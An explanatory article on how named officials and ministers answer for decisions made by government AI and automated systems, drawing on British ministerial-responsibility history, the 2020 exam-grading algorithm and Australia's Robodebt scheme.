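# Named human signatories and ministerial responsibility for decisions made by government AI

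## What it means to sign for a decision and answer for it

A signatory is a named person who certifies a decision, or a system that produces decisions, and whom others can call to account for it. Ministers sign orders, engineers sign drawings and doctors sign prescriptions. This practice is harder to apply when software makes part of the decision, as it now does in many public offices. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, cites a tool the Home Office has used to grade visa applications by risk and an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions has used to choose which welfare claims to investigate. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that British government has used at least fifty-five automated systems.

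When a government AI system makes a mistake, somebody has to explain it and put it right. Britain's traditional answer is individual ministerial responsibility, the convention that a minister explains the department's actions to parliament and, in serious cases, resigns over them. How faithfully ministers have followed it is disputed. Some people now propose a more specific rule, that a designated official should sign for each decision made by government AI and answer for it personally.

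No single text founded this proposal. The closest is a page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course, with the line "A computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, relays an acquaintance's account that someone found the page among their father's work papers, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archivists could not locate a copy. As far as Willison can tell, the image first appeared online in February 2017.

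It is hard to dispute that nobody can fine, dismiss or cross-examine a computer. That does not mean computers must never make decisions, because a person might take on the accountability instead. The sign-off proposals rely on this idea, but they differ over how much one person can sensibly take on.

### Three forms of the proposal

The most demanding form is decision-level sign-off, in which a human approves each decision before it takes effect. The European Parliament's 2021 resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* takes this position for police and court work. It says that any decision that changes a person's legal position, or affects the person in a comparable way, must come from "a human, who can be held accountable". According to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal, the Parliament also asked that humans be "ultimately responsible for, and able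 to overrule" automated decisions in professional services, such as those of lawyers. The strictest wording comes from *Every Automated Action Needs an Accountable Human*, an anonymous web page that carries no authority. It would tie every API call (a request that one program sends to another) to "a specific, liable human being".

Volume makes this form difficult. An official who must approve a thousand decisions in a seven-hour day has about twenty-five seconds for each. If the official has ten minutes for each instead, the agency needs roughly as many people as it would have needed without the machine and loses most of the saving that led it to automate.

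Under system-level sign-off, a human approves the system once, with conditions, and its individual decisions then issue without review. Australia has moved towards this form in stages. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountable officials*, an early version of the federal rules, required each agency to appoint an accountable official (AO) to carry out the government's AI policy, but added that the policy "does not make AOs responsible for the agency's AI use cases". Under the DTA's newer *Standard for accountability*, every use of AI within the policy's scope needs an "accountable use case owner", who assesses its impact, monitors it and repeats the assessment when required. The agency using the AI enters the owner's name and email address in a register. The DTA last updated this standard on 1 December 2025.

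Other versions leave it less clear that the responsible party is a human being. In July 2022 the British government proposed that developers and users of AI, including private firms, should "identify a legal person to be responsible for AI", according to the Law Society Gazette's *British AI plans require named 'legal person'* (2022). A company is also a legal person, so a firm could satisfy that principle by naming itself. *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that an organisation must designate an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner", with formal authority to approve a system, before deployment. It is similarly ambiguous, defining this owner at one point as an individual or role and at another as an individual or entity.

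In the third form, one office-holder answers for everything the system does, whether or not he or she approved it. The responsibility comes with the office, so nobody signs anything new. The Carltona principle in British public law is an old version of this. When a statute gives a minister a duty, a member of the department may usually perform it, and the minister "accepts responsibility" for that person, in the words of a judgment that Illingworth quotes. An attribution clause, a statutory rule that treats a computer's decision as the decision of a named office-holder, extends the arrangement from civil servants to software. British financial regulators reached a similar result without a new rule. They asked firms whether AI needed its own designated senior manager, and the replies were generally opposed. According to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026), the regulators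 instead confirmed that the manager who already answers for a business area, such as retail lending, automatically answers for the AI used in it.

The State of Georgia (2025) argued for a chief AI officer on the grounds that when each team answers for its own part, nobody answers for the whole. But a single named official is not always appointed to answer for decisions. OMB, the White House budget office, tells each US federal agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer to "champion" its AI goals, which makes the officer primarily an advocate for the technology.

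Accountability also depends on the people to whom the office-holder answers, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards find Parliament and the courts poorly equipped to scrutinise automated government. A minister's willingness to answer will not help much if nobody in the chamber knows what to ask. They propose impact assessments before deployment and audits of the algorithms as part of the duty of candour, which obliges a public authority to give a court the full facts.

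### What a signature can do

People expect at least four different things from a signature, and an arrangement that supplies one of them may supply none of the others.

A signature can show who decided, and a name is enough for this if someone keeps the accompanying records. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) calls for a trail from which an agency can reconstruct who approved a system, with what limits, and what changed afterwards. Later changes are easy to leave out of the record, but an approval from two years ago is weak evidence about a system that the vendor has since altered several times.

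A signature can also certify that somebody made a check. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had marked down applications containing the word "women". *Artificial Intelligence on Trial* uses the case to illustrate the role of its accountability owner, here the head of human resources, who would sign off on fairness audits of such a tool. By signing, the head of human resources would vouch for the audit but not for the decision on any particular applicant, so a rejected applicant may still have a good complaint.

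Answering for a decision also involves accepting personal liability, meaning a loss that falls on the official as an individual, such as repayment, damages, a fine, prosecution, dismissal or the loss of a licence. The preprint adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's view that accountability needs identifiable actors, a mechanism for making them answer, and enforceable consequences. By that test, the Australian standard is incomplete. It provides for an identifiable owner and for records that auditors can use, but it lists no penalty for an owner who does the job badly.

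Finally, a signature can give the citizen someone to question. This is answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision whether or not a penalty follows. AI causes the most trouble here. Sales notes that English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, though statute or fairness often requires them. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who sets a prisoner's tariff, the term to serve as punishment, must show "how his mind is working". A machine-learning system finds its own patterns in the data and may not give weight to any variable that a person could identify. Sales thinks that even experienced engineers may be unable to understand some of these systems. An official who signs the output of one can report having followed it, but that does not show how anyone's mind was working. The official also cannot safely write the reasons later, because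 courts resist justifications produced after the event.

Sales does not think automation must have this effect. He points out that designers can build a system to leave a good audit trail, which could make it easier to give reasons than it is now. So the objection applies to opaque systems, and to officials who sign for them without asking for anything better.

### Political, managerial, civil and criminal responsibility

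What a signatory stands to lose depends on who imposes the penalty. Political responsibility is owed to parliament and voters, and the penalty is loss of office. The Dutch tax authority used an automated risk-scoring system that flagged thousands of families for investigation over childcare benefits, disproportionately those with dual nationality. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, but according to an unsigned GDEF article, no individual official could be held responsible for the discrimination.

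Managers answer to an employer or a regulator. The British senior managers whom Noon describes must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee the AI in their area. If they cannot, the regulator can investigate and sanction them personally. Noon is writing opinion, and he advises boards on this subject, so his claim that the pattern is spreading well beyond finance deserves some caution.

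Civil responsibility is owed to the injured person, who sues for compensation. A claim against an organisation can compensate the injured without any individual losing anything. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that numerous lawsuits followed against the manufacturer. The fault was in the software, and the technicians running the machine could learn of it only from patients who felt pain.

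Someone who is criminally responsible answers to the state, and the state almost always looks for a person to hold responsible. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in safety features, which could have braked for her, did not work while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed the driver glancing down before the impact. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver. When Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced a possible manslaughter case.

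### Rubber stamps and moral crumple zones

A signature can become meaningless in two separate ways. Rubber-stamping is signing without the time, information or freedom to reach a different conclusion. It results from the signatory's working conditions, and the paperwork may still look perfect. FedScoop observes that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to take part in the decision, while lacking the expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and miss evidence against it. Experimenters have studied it in doctors, among others, and it can affect even an official who has plenty of time and the whole file. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* reports the argument of the scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich that this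 bias can distort a process from within even though the law counts that process as human-controlled. Extra time is the obvious remedy for rubber-stamping but may do very little for automation bias.

Green (2022) examined rules that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm the algorithms cause. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review and approval. This is a serious alternative to a named signatory, since a democratic body rather than a single official would have the final say on whether the system is used.

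Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having barely controlled the system, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person. Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the sequence and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

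Aviation law shows how a rule that names one person can leave that person with the blame when an automated system is involved. Under US regulations the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, and courts have upheld that rule for decades as autopilots have taken over more of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be at fault. An official who signs for a certified government system could end up in much the same position.

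The analogy has limits. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and set legal liability aside. She also grants that automation has made flying much safer. The operators she discusses had only minutes to act in an emergency, whereas an official who signs for a benefits system can normally read the file, ask questions and decline. If the official could in practice have declined, blaming him or her is not a misattribution.

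### Five questions for every case

Arrangements for signing differ enormously between a tax office, a courtroom and a medicines factory. Five questions make them comparable.

1. **Who is named?** It may be an individual, an office or an organisation. Australian agencies may split an owner's accountability between business and technology staff, and the owner may delegate the actions, so even a register with a name in every row can leave the answer open.
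2. **What exactly do they sign for?** A person may certify one decision, a system within stated limits, an audit, or everything that a department does. Blame often reaches further than the signature did.
3. **What can they lose?** The answer may be a job, money, a licence, liberty, or nothing at all. Too little makes the signature a formality. Too much invites defensive administration, in which officials delay, refuse or over-document decisions to protect themselves rather than the public.
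4. **Can they refuse at bearable cost?** Nextgov wants someone in each agency to have the power to halt or narrow the use of a system without first passing through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. A signatory who would lose a promotion by saying no does not have that power, whatever the job description states.
5. **What happened when an error surfaced?** The signatory may have explained it, paid for it, or taken the blame for people with more control. In some cases nobody looked for the signature.

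## Britain since Crichel Down: when ministers resign and when they do not

Under individual ministerial responsibility, a British minister already answers for everything the department does, including what its software does. If the convention works, a further named signatory may add little. It is less clear whether the convention ever worked the way people remember, and that memory usually goes back to one resignation, over Crichel Down in 1954. In *Individual Ministerial Responsibility*, Jordan describes discussing the resignations of 1982 with several MPs, none of whom had a coherent definition of the convention, though they half remembered Crichel Down and a minister who did the right thing.

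### The Crichel Down affair

Crichel Down is 725 acres of downland in Dorset. The Air Ministry bought it from three owners before the Second World War to use as a bombing range, and the Ministry of Agriculture took it over in 1950. The Agricultural Land Commission, an independent body that managed farmland for the minister, wanted to equip it as a single farm and let it to one tenant. In June 1952 Commander Marten, whose wife had inherited one of the original estates, asked for her family's land back.

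The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, asked the commission for advice and sent his junior minister, Lord Carrington, to look at the site. Both favoured the single farm, and Dugdale refused Marten's request. As was its normal practice, the commission had given him its conclusion without the material behind it. He also wrongly believed that the two large estates had sold their land voluntarily. The ministry then sold the whole block to the Commissioners of Crown Lands, who already had a tenant in mind. Other farmers had been promised that their applications would be considered, but the people handling the sale learned of this only when Crown Lands felt morally bound to its own candidate.

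Rumours of corruption led Dugdale to order a public inquiry in October 1953. Sir Andrew Clark, the barrister who conducted it, found no bribery or personal dishonesty, but he criticised five civil servants. Dugdale at first decided to take no action against them, and The Spectator (1954) called his performance in the Commons lamentable. A small committee then reviewed the five officials' cases and recommended moving one to other duties. On 20 July 1954, Dugdale told the Commons that he "must accept full responsibility to Parliament for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials" (Hansard, 1954). He ended the speech by announcing his resignation.

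Dugdale's resignation is a poor example of a minister giving up office for the errors of his staff, though it sounds like one. He had made the main decision himself, and in his resignation speech he said he was confident it had been right. His departure did not shield the officials, because the inquiry had named and blamed them five weeks earlier. He had also lost the support of his own side. George Brown, speaking for the opposition, said that government backbenchers had "hunted and harassed him". Jordan concludes that Dugdale resigned because he refused to accept that his original decision was wrong, and that, since he was near the end of his career, he did little more than retire early.

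### What a minister must defend, correct or disown

The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, closed the debate. He was answering critics who thought that the doctrine forced ministers to protect officials whatever they had done, so that officials answered to nobody. He distinguished four situations:

1. The official carried out the minister's explicit order. The minister must protect the official.
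2. The official acted properly under the minister's policy. The minister must protect and defend the official.
3. The official made a mistake or caused a delay, but not on an important question of policy and not where it seriously involved someone's individual rights. The minister acknowledges the mistake, accepts responsibility despite having had no part in it, and promises to correct it, without exposing the official to public criticism.
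4. The official did something reprehensible, which the minister did not know about and disapproves of. The minister need not defend it, but must still tell Parliament what went wrong.

None of the four mentions resignation. They also don't cover honest mistakes that seriously damage someone's rights, which are too grave to count as minor errors but not blameworthy enough for a minister to disown. Software that wrongly stops a person's benefits would often make this kind of mistake.

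Maxwell Fyfe also took up the objection that government had grown too large for any minister to follow. A minister, he said, can give standing instructions and set rules about which matters officials must bring to him, so a minister who knew nothing of an error may still be at fault for running a department in which nobody had to report it. Reginald Maudling, a later Home Secretary, took the same view. He said that his department received a million and a half letters a year, any one of which might lead to disaster, and that a minister could not be blamed for someone else's mistake unless he had failed to guard against mistakes of that sort. This standard is close to the system-level sign-off proposed for AI decades later.

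Jordan thinks Maxwell Fyfe's formula left ministers with very little to answer for. If an official followed orders or policy, the government can treat the matter as a collective decision. Otherwise, the official can take the blame.

### The Carltona principle

In 1943, eleven years before Crichel Down, the Court of Appeal considered whether an official could exercise a minister's power. The Commissioners of Works had used wartime regulations to requisition a factory belonging to a company called Carltona. The company objected that the power belonged to the First Commissioner, who was a minister, but an assistant secretary in his ministry had made the decision. The court rejected the argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had too many functions to perform them all in person, so a responsible official's decision was constitutionally the minister's decision. On this theory, the official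 exercises the minister's power without the minister delegating it.

Greene relied on Parliament to hold ministers to account if they left important decisions to officials who were too junior. His own court offered the factory's owners little. The case summary *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* reproduces a passage in which he said that judges had "no power at all to inquire into the reasonableness" of what officials did in good faith and within their powers. Judges have since become much readier to review government decisions, but Carltona still assumes that Parliament will question ministers about whom their departments trust to decide. If Parliament does not, the principle attributes the decision to a minister who did not make it and does not have to explain it.

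Some powers are too serious for officials to exercise on a minister's behalf. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered his detention, as the court held the law required. Without legislation, it is uncertain whether a computer can exercise a minister's powers as an official can, which is why some legislatures have passed attribution clauses.

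### Counting the resignations

Two years after Crichel Down, the political scientist S. E. Finer tested the belief that ministers resign over mismanagement. By Jordan's account he discussed twenty cases from 1855 to 1954, about one every five years, and called them "a tiny number compared with the known instances of mismanagement and blunderings". Ministers resigned mainly when no party had a majority in the Commons or, more importantly, when they had alienated their own party. The size of the error did not decide whether a minister resigned. A prime minister could prevent a resignation by moving the minister to another department, or make it painless by giving the minister a new post soon afterwards.

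Apart from Crichel Down, the most recent good example Jordan finds of a minister resigning over other people's errors is Robert Lowe in 1864. Lowe resigned because his department had been censoring school inspectors' reports. A select committee then found that he had expressly forbidden the censorship. He was nearly blind and had the reports read aloud to him, so he could not detect it.

Jordan found no resignation between Crichel Down and 1982 over the departmental failures for which people invoked the convention. When the Vehicle and General insurance company collapsed in 1971, about a million motorists lost their cover. A tribunal found an under-secretary, a senior official, negligent. Six ministers had been in charge of the relevant division during the period, but little of its work had reached any of them, and neither the tribunal nor Parliament criticised them. In 1982 Lord Carrington,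 by then Foreign Secretary, resigned after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Jordan thinks he was so well regarded afterwards precisely because his resignation seemed unreasonable.

*Ministerial Resignations 1945–97* (Dowding and Kang, 1998) is the first fully quantified study of post-war resignations, and it also covers the occasions when ministers stayed. Subrahmanyam's figures, published on an LSE blog in 2010, run to the end of Tony Blair's premiership.

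| Period | All resignations | Over errors or poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–64 | 21 | 4 |
| 1964–79 | 25 | 1 |
| Thatcher, 1979–90 | 16 | 7 |
| Major, 1990–97 | 25 | 4 |
| Blair, 1997–2007 | 36 | 5 |

Of the 123 resignations, 21 were over errors or poor performance and 68 were over policy disagreements. Five ministers resigned over errors in the 34 years to 1979 and sixteen in the 28 years after it, which does not fit well with the familiar story that such resignations have declined. But the category includes ministers' own mistakes as well as their officials', so it probably overstates how often ministers resigned over their department's mistakes. Nobody knows how many errors there were to resign over.

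Larger totals from recent years are even weaker evidence of departmental error. The teaching site tutor2u counts 48 ministerial resignations under Boris Johnson, but around thirty came in the few days of July 2022 that forced him from office. Whole British governments do not resign over administrative failure either, so there is no counterpart to the Dutch cabinet's resignation over childcare benefits. University of London's *in blunderland* (2013) looked for a British parallel to a similar resignation abroad and found no administration in modern times that had fallen over domestic failings.

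The best evidence on why ministers lose their jobs comes from Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding (2009), in *The Impact of Individual and Collective Performance on Ministerial Tenure*. They searched *The Times* from 1945 to 1997 for episodes in which a minister was severely criticised or called on to resign. They found 225, of which 111 concerned an error by the minister or the department. They then estimated each minister's chance of leaving at a given moment, given that the minister had lasted that long. A first episode roughly doubled that chance, and a second multiplied it by a further seven to nine. In governments that lasted a full term, 70 per cent of ministers who had faced no such episode survived to the end, against 30 per cent of those who had faced at least one.

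Prime ministers therefore do punish ministers who attract trouble. But the study counts any departure from government, including removal in a reshuffle, and the resignation calls it counts cover scandals and policy disputes as well as errors, so it measures political damage more than responsibility. It also found that ministers became less likely to leave as calls for their colleagues to resign accumulated. With full controls, each further call anywhere in the government cut a minister's risk of leaving at any given time by about 18 per cent, though simpler models gave only 3 or 4 per cent. The researchers explain this by arguing that a prime minister judges ministers against one another and makes allowance for problems that affect the whole government. If that is right, a minister whose department bought a faulty AI system might be safer if several other departments had bought it too.

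### Agencies, and the prison escapes of 1994 and 1995

From 1988 British governments moved much of the civil service's work into executive agencies. A chief executive ran each agency's operations under a published framework, while the minister set policy. The Prison Service became an agency in 1993, headed by Derek Lewis, a businessman. Prisoners escaped from Whitemoor prison in September 1994 and from Parkhurst in January 1995. In October 1995 an inquiry by General Sir John Learmont severely criticised the service. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, then dismissed Lewis and kept his own job, telling the Commons that the failures were operational.

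Lewis replied that Howard had involved himself in operations all along. They disagreed most sharply about the governor of Parkhurst. Lewis said Howard had pressed him to suspend the governor at once and threatened to overrule him when he refused, while Howard maintained that he had not overruled Lewis. Learmont's report gave Lewis some support, since it found that the agency had sent ministers about a thousand documents in roughly four months. Lewis sued for wrongful dismissal, and the Home Office settled.

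In 1997, both Houses of Parliament responded to the Lewis affair and the Scott inquiry into arms sales to Iraq by passing resolutions on ministers' duties. These oblige ministers to explain the decisions and actions of their departments and executive agencies to Parliament, and to take criticism for them there. Howard, by then a peer, defended his distinction in evidence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* (2012). He said ministers were accountable to Parliament for everything in their department's remit, but not responsible for all of it. The committee saw no constitutional difference between the two words. Others had already told it that ministers often involve themselves in carrying out policy, which makes the line hard to draw.

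Software makes the line between policy and operations even harder to draw. A fraud-detection system refers claims for investigation when they score above a set threshold. That threshold determines how many innocent people the department will investigate, which most people would call policy, but it looks operational because a technician enters it.

### The 2020 exam grades

For England's exam-grading algorithm, a minister set the aim and a separate body designed the method, a fixed statistical procedure with no machine learning. In March 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades as similar as possible to that of previous years. Teachers tend to predict generously, so using their grades alone would have broken that instruction.

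For A-levels, the exams that decide university places, each school submitted a grade for every pupil in every subject and ranked its pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. It started with the school's results in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. It then gave out the grades in rank order. If the calculation allowed a class two top grades, the two highest-ranked pupils received them and the third did not, whatever the teacher had predicted.

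In large classes, only the teacher's ranking of pupils affected the result, not the teacher's grade. The calculation was too unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone for those, and combined them with the calculation for classes of roughly five to fifteen. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results was limited by those results.

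When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments. After protests, Williamson and Ofqual abandoned the calculation on 17 August and let pupils have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards quote the researcher Joanna Redden, who uses the affair as an example of people learning about an automated system only after it goes wrong. But Ofqual had consulted on its approach in the spring, and the Commons Education Committee had raised concerns about the approach's fairness in July.

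Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because the prime minister wanted "fresh official leadership" there. The same day Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Williamson apologised and stayed until a reshuffle in September 2021.

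This was the wrong way round by Maxwell Fyfe's standards, which require ministers to protect officials who properly carry out their policy. Keeping the grade distribution steady was Williamson's policy. He had a partial defence, since Ofqual is legally independent and had designed the method itself, but its chair later told MPs that the regulator had first advised holding the exams with social distancing. In 2002 an earlier education secretary, Estelle Morris, dismissed the chairman of the exams regulator during another row about A-level grades, but she also resigned a month later, saying that she had not been as effective as she should have been.

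### Accounting officers and ministerial directions

In each British government department, one official, the accounting officer, answers personally and can object on the record. This is normally the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The accounting officer signs the department's accounts and answers to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for its spending. Civil servants usually speak to Parliament only on their minister's behalf, but this rule does not fully apply to accounting officers because their responsibility is personal.

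The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, tells the accounting officer to test spending proposals against four standards: regularity (roughly, whether Parliament has authorised the spending), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails any of them and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer must ask for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. If the minister gives one, the accounting officer carries it out and sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally alerts the Public Accounts Committee. The committee then holds the minister, not the official, responsible for the decision.

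In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he thought a bad use of the aid budget. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to proceed. The objection later became public, a campaign group went to court, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. In 2022 Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office declined to certify the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Its value for money depended on deterring others from crossing the Channel, and he considered the evidence of deterrence too uncertain. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed, and the Supreme Court found the policy unlawful the following year. Neither Hurd nor Patel resigned over these outcomes, but the directions made it clear that the officials had not recommended the spending.

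The model would carry over easily to government AI. An accounting officer could raise Rycroft's objection to a supplier's claim that its system detects fraud. The arrangement is useful because the official can refuse without resigning and the minister can openly overrule the refusal, so each puts their name to the part of the decision they made.

Accounting officers' responsibility has limits, though. It covers spending, and an inexpensive system that treats a few thousand people badly may pass a value-for-money test. Accounting officers also answer for totals rather than individual cases. Auditors have qualified the benefits department's accounts every year since the late 1980s because of fraud and error, and its accounting officers have kept explaining the figures to MPs. That puts steady pressure on the error rate but does nothing for a claimant who wants to know why her own payment stopped.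 The committee's only sanction is an uncomfortable hearing and any damage it does to a career.

### Is the convention dead?

Critics of the convention can point out that Finer found almost no resignations for officials' errors, even in the period the convention's folklore comes from, and that the people who left in 1995 and 2020 were officials. Some critics have also thought the rule unfair in principle. The Spectator (1967) compared it to the military practice of making one officer answer for a whole inventory of stores, from blankets to radar sets. Margaret Hodge, who then chaired the Public Accounts Committee, told the Constitution Committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and now had 34,000, even after the growth of the Ministry of Justice. She thought one cabinet minister could not be accountable for them all.

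If the critics are right, making a minister answerable for AI will not deter anybody from deploying a bad system, because the minister can expect to keep the job if it fails. Adding a named official below the minister could make matters worse by giving the minister someone else to dismiss. Lewis and Collier were both named officials with clear remits, and both lost their posts while their ministers stayed. A named AI official would need the accounting officer's power to refuse on the record and pass the decision upwards.

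On the other reading, the convention's substance was always the duty to account to Parliament, not resignation. Maxwell Fyfe said that even a minister who had no part in an error "remains constitutionally responsible to Parliament for the fact that something has gone wrong", and must explain it. The Constitution Committee similarly argued that if ministers could answer a question by saying that someone else had made the decision, MPs would learn nothing, and ministers would use the excuse when it suited them while still taking credit for successes. It concluded that the convention "leaves no gaps". Ministers also still lose office for failing in this duty. Amber Rudd resigned as Home Secretary in 2018, during the scandal over the Home Office's treatment of long-settled Caribbean migrants. She said she was resigning because she had inadvertently misled a Commons committee about targets for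 removing people from the country.

The evidence favours this second reading. The resignation studies show that ministers seldom resign over departmental errors, as we would expect if they never undertook to, and resolutions of both Houses now back the duty to explain. This reading also demands more of a minister answering for AI. "The algorithm did it" would not be an acceptable answer, any more than "an official did it" is. The minister would have to explain why the department trusted this system with this kind of decision, as Greene expected ministers to explain their choice of officials, and what the department has done for people whose cases the system got wrong.

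That depends on the department being able to find out what happened. Ofqual could describe every step of its calculation, so Williamson could explain the results, even if parents did not like the explanation. A minister whose department had bought a system that nobody could interpret might truthfully tell the Commons that the reason for a decision was unknown. That would not mislead Parliament, so the minister would not lose the job over it as Rudd did over her answer, but MPs and the person affected would have no account of the decision. The minister's duty to explain therefore has to begin before deployment, by refusing to use a system for decisions that the department could not afterwards explain.

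## Robodebt: who answered for Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt was the automated process the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to demand welfare money back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The software did fixed arithmetic, like the formula behind England's 2020 exam grades, so anyone who read its rules could have seen the fault. Senior officials signed for the scheme before ministers approved it, and three official investigations have since examined what they did. Robodebt is therefore a good test of what signatures achieve when the software is easy to understand.

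### How averaging made debts

Australia adjusts income support to what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which made the payments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. Robodebt's software compared the two records and prompted people to explain any mismatch online. If someone did not reply or could not explain the mismatch, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as that person's actual income.

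A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the year's other 13 on benefit, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. Because benefit falls as income rises, the software calculates an overpayment for all 13 and issues a demand, although the person owes nothing. DHS often averaged over whatever employment period the employer had entered, so accurate dates could prevent the error, but only if the person's pay was steady between them. Students were especially exposed because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains on Austaxpolicy.

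Before Robodebt, DHS compliance officers normally looked for evidence from the recipient or the employer, and used an average only when that failed or the recipient agreed to it. Robodebt removed this search, so recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. DHS routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, and could also deduct the money from a current benefit or seize a tax refund. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide, and neither department responded by reviewing the whole scheme.

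The original plan was to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years and save about A$1 billion. Governments later extended it to more years. The government eventually had to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The scheme was also unlawful. The Social Security Act required DHS to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and an average does not show what a person earned in each one. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said so in September 2019, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million on top of the refunds. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after claimants returned to court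 with evidence of what officials had known.

### Who approved it, and what they knew

DSS obtained legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. DHS officials were developing the proposal at about the same time. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that one of them, Tenille Collins, was uneasy that nobody had tested it with policy, legal or outside experts, and that her director shared her reservations but felt he had no time.

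On 12 February 2015 DHS sent Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, a written briefing called an executive minute. On the Royal Commission's reading, DHS advised him that averaging was likely to misstate people's fortnightly income and that the law would have to change before DHS could use it in this way. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, allowing the two departments to develop the idea further.

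On 27 February Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for the work, told two DSS officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the draft cabinet proposal and added a statement that DHS would assess income as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in Robodebt, concludes that he knew all along that averaging would be central. By late March the two DSS officials had also realised this, but had accepted DHS's view that it was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. Their superior, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, apparently still believed that the scheme would not use averaging.

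The heads of the two departments, Finn Pratt at DSS and Kathryn Campbell at DHS, signed off the final version of the proposal. It did not mention averaging, and its checklist did not disclose that legislation might be necessary. Morrison submitted it to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee as one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, and the committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

Morrison left the portfolio that September, and his successor, Christian Porter, inherited a scheme that cabinet had already approved. A pilot indicated that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. But through 2016, officials sent the minister reports of record numbers of reviews and left out the system faults and their staff's warnings. Alan Tudge, who became human services minister that year, learned in January 2017 that a DHS worker had told a journalist about incorrect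 debts. Within 15 minutes, he dictated a response that did not address those debts.

In the same month, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman asked DSS for its legal advice, and Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. After a second request, DSS sent it with a more favourable opinion that it had obtained since the inquiry began. The covering explanation falsely stated that DHS had altered the scheme to meet DSS's concerns. DSS also withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that they had advised on essentially the same scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was consistent with the law.

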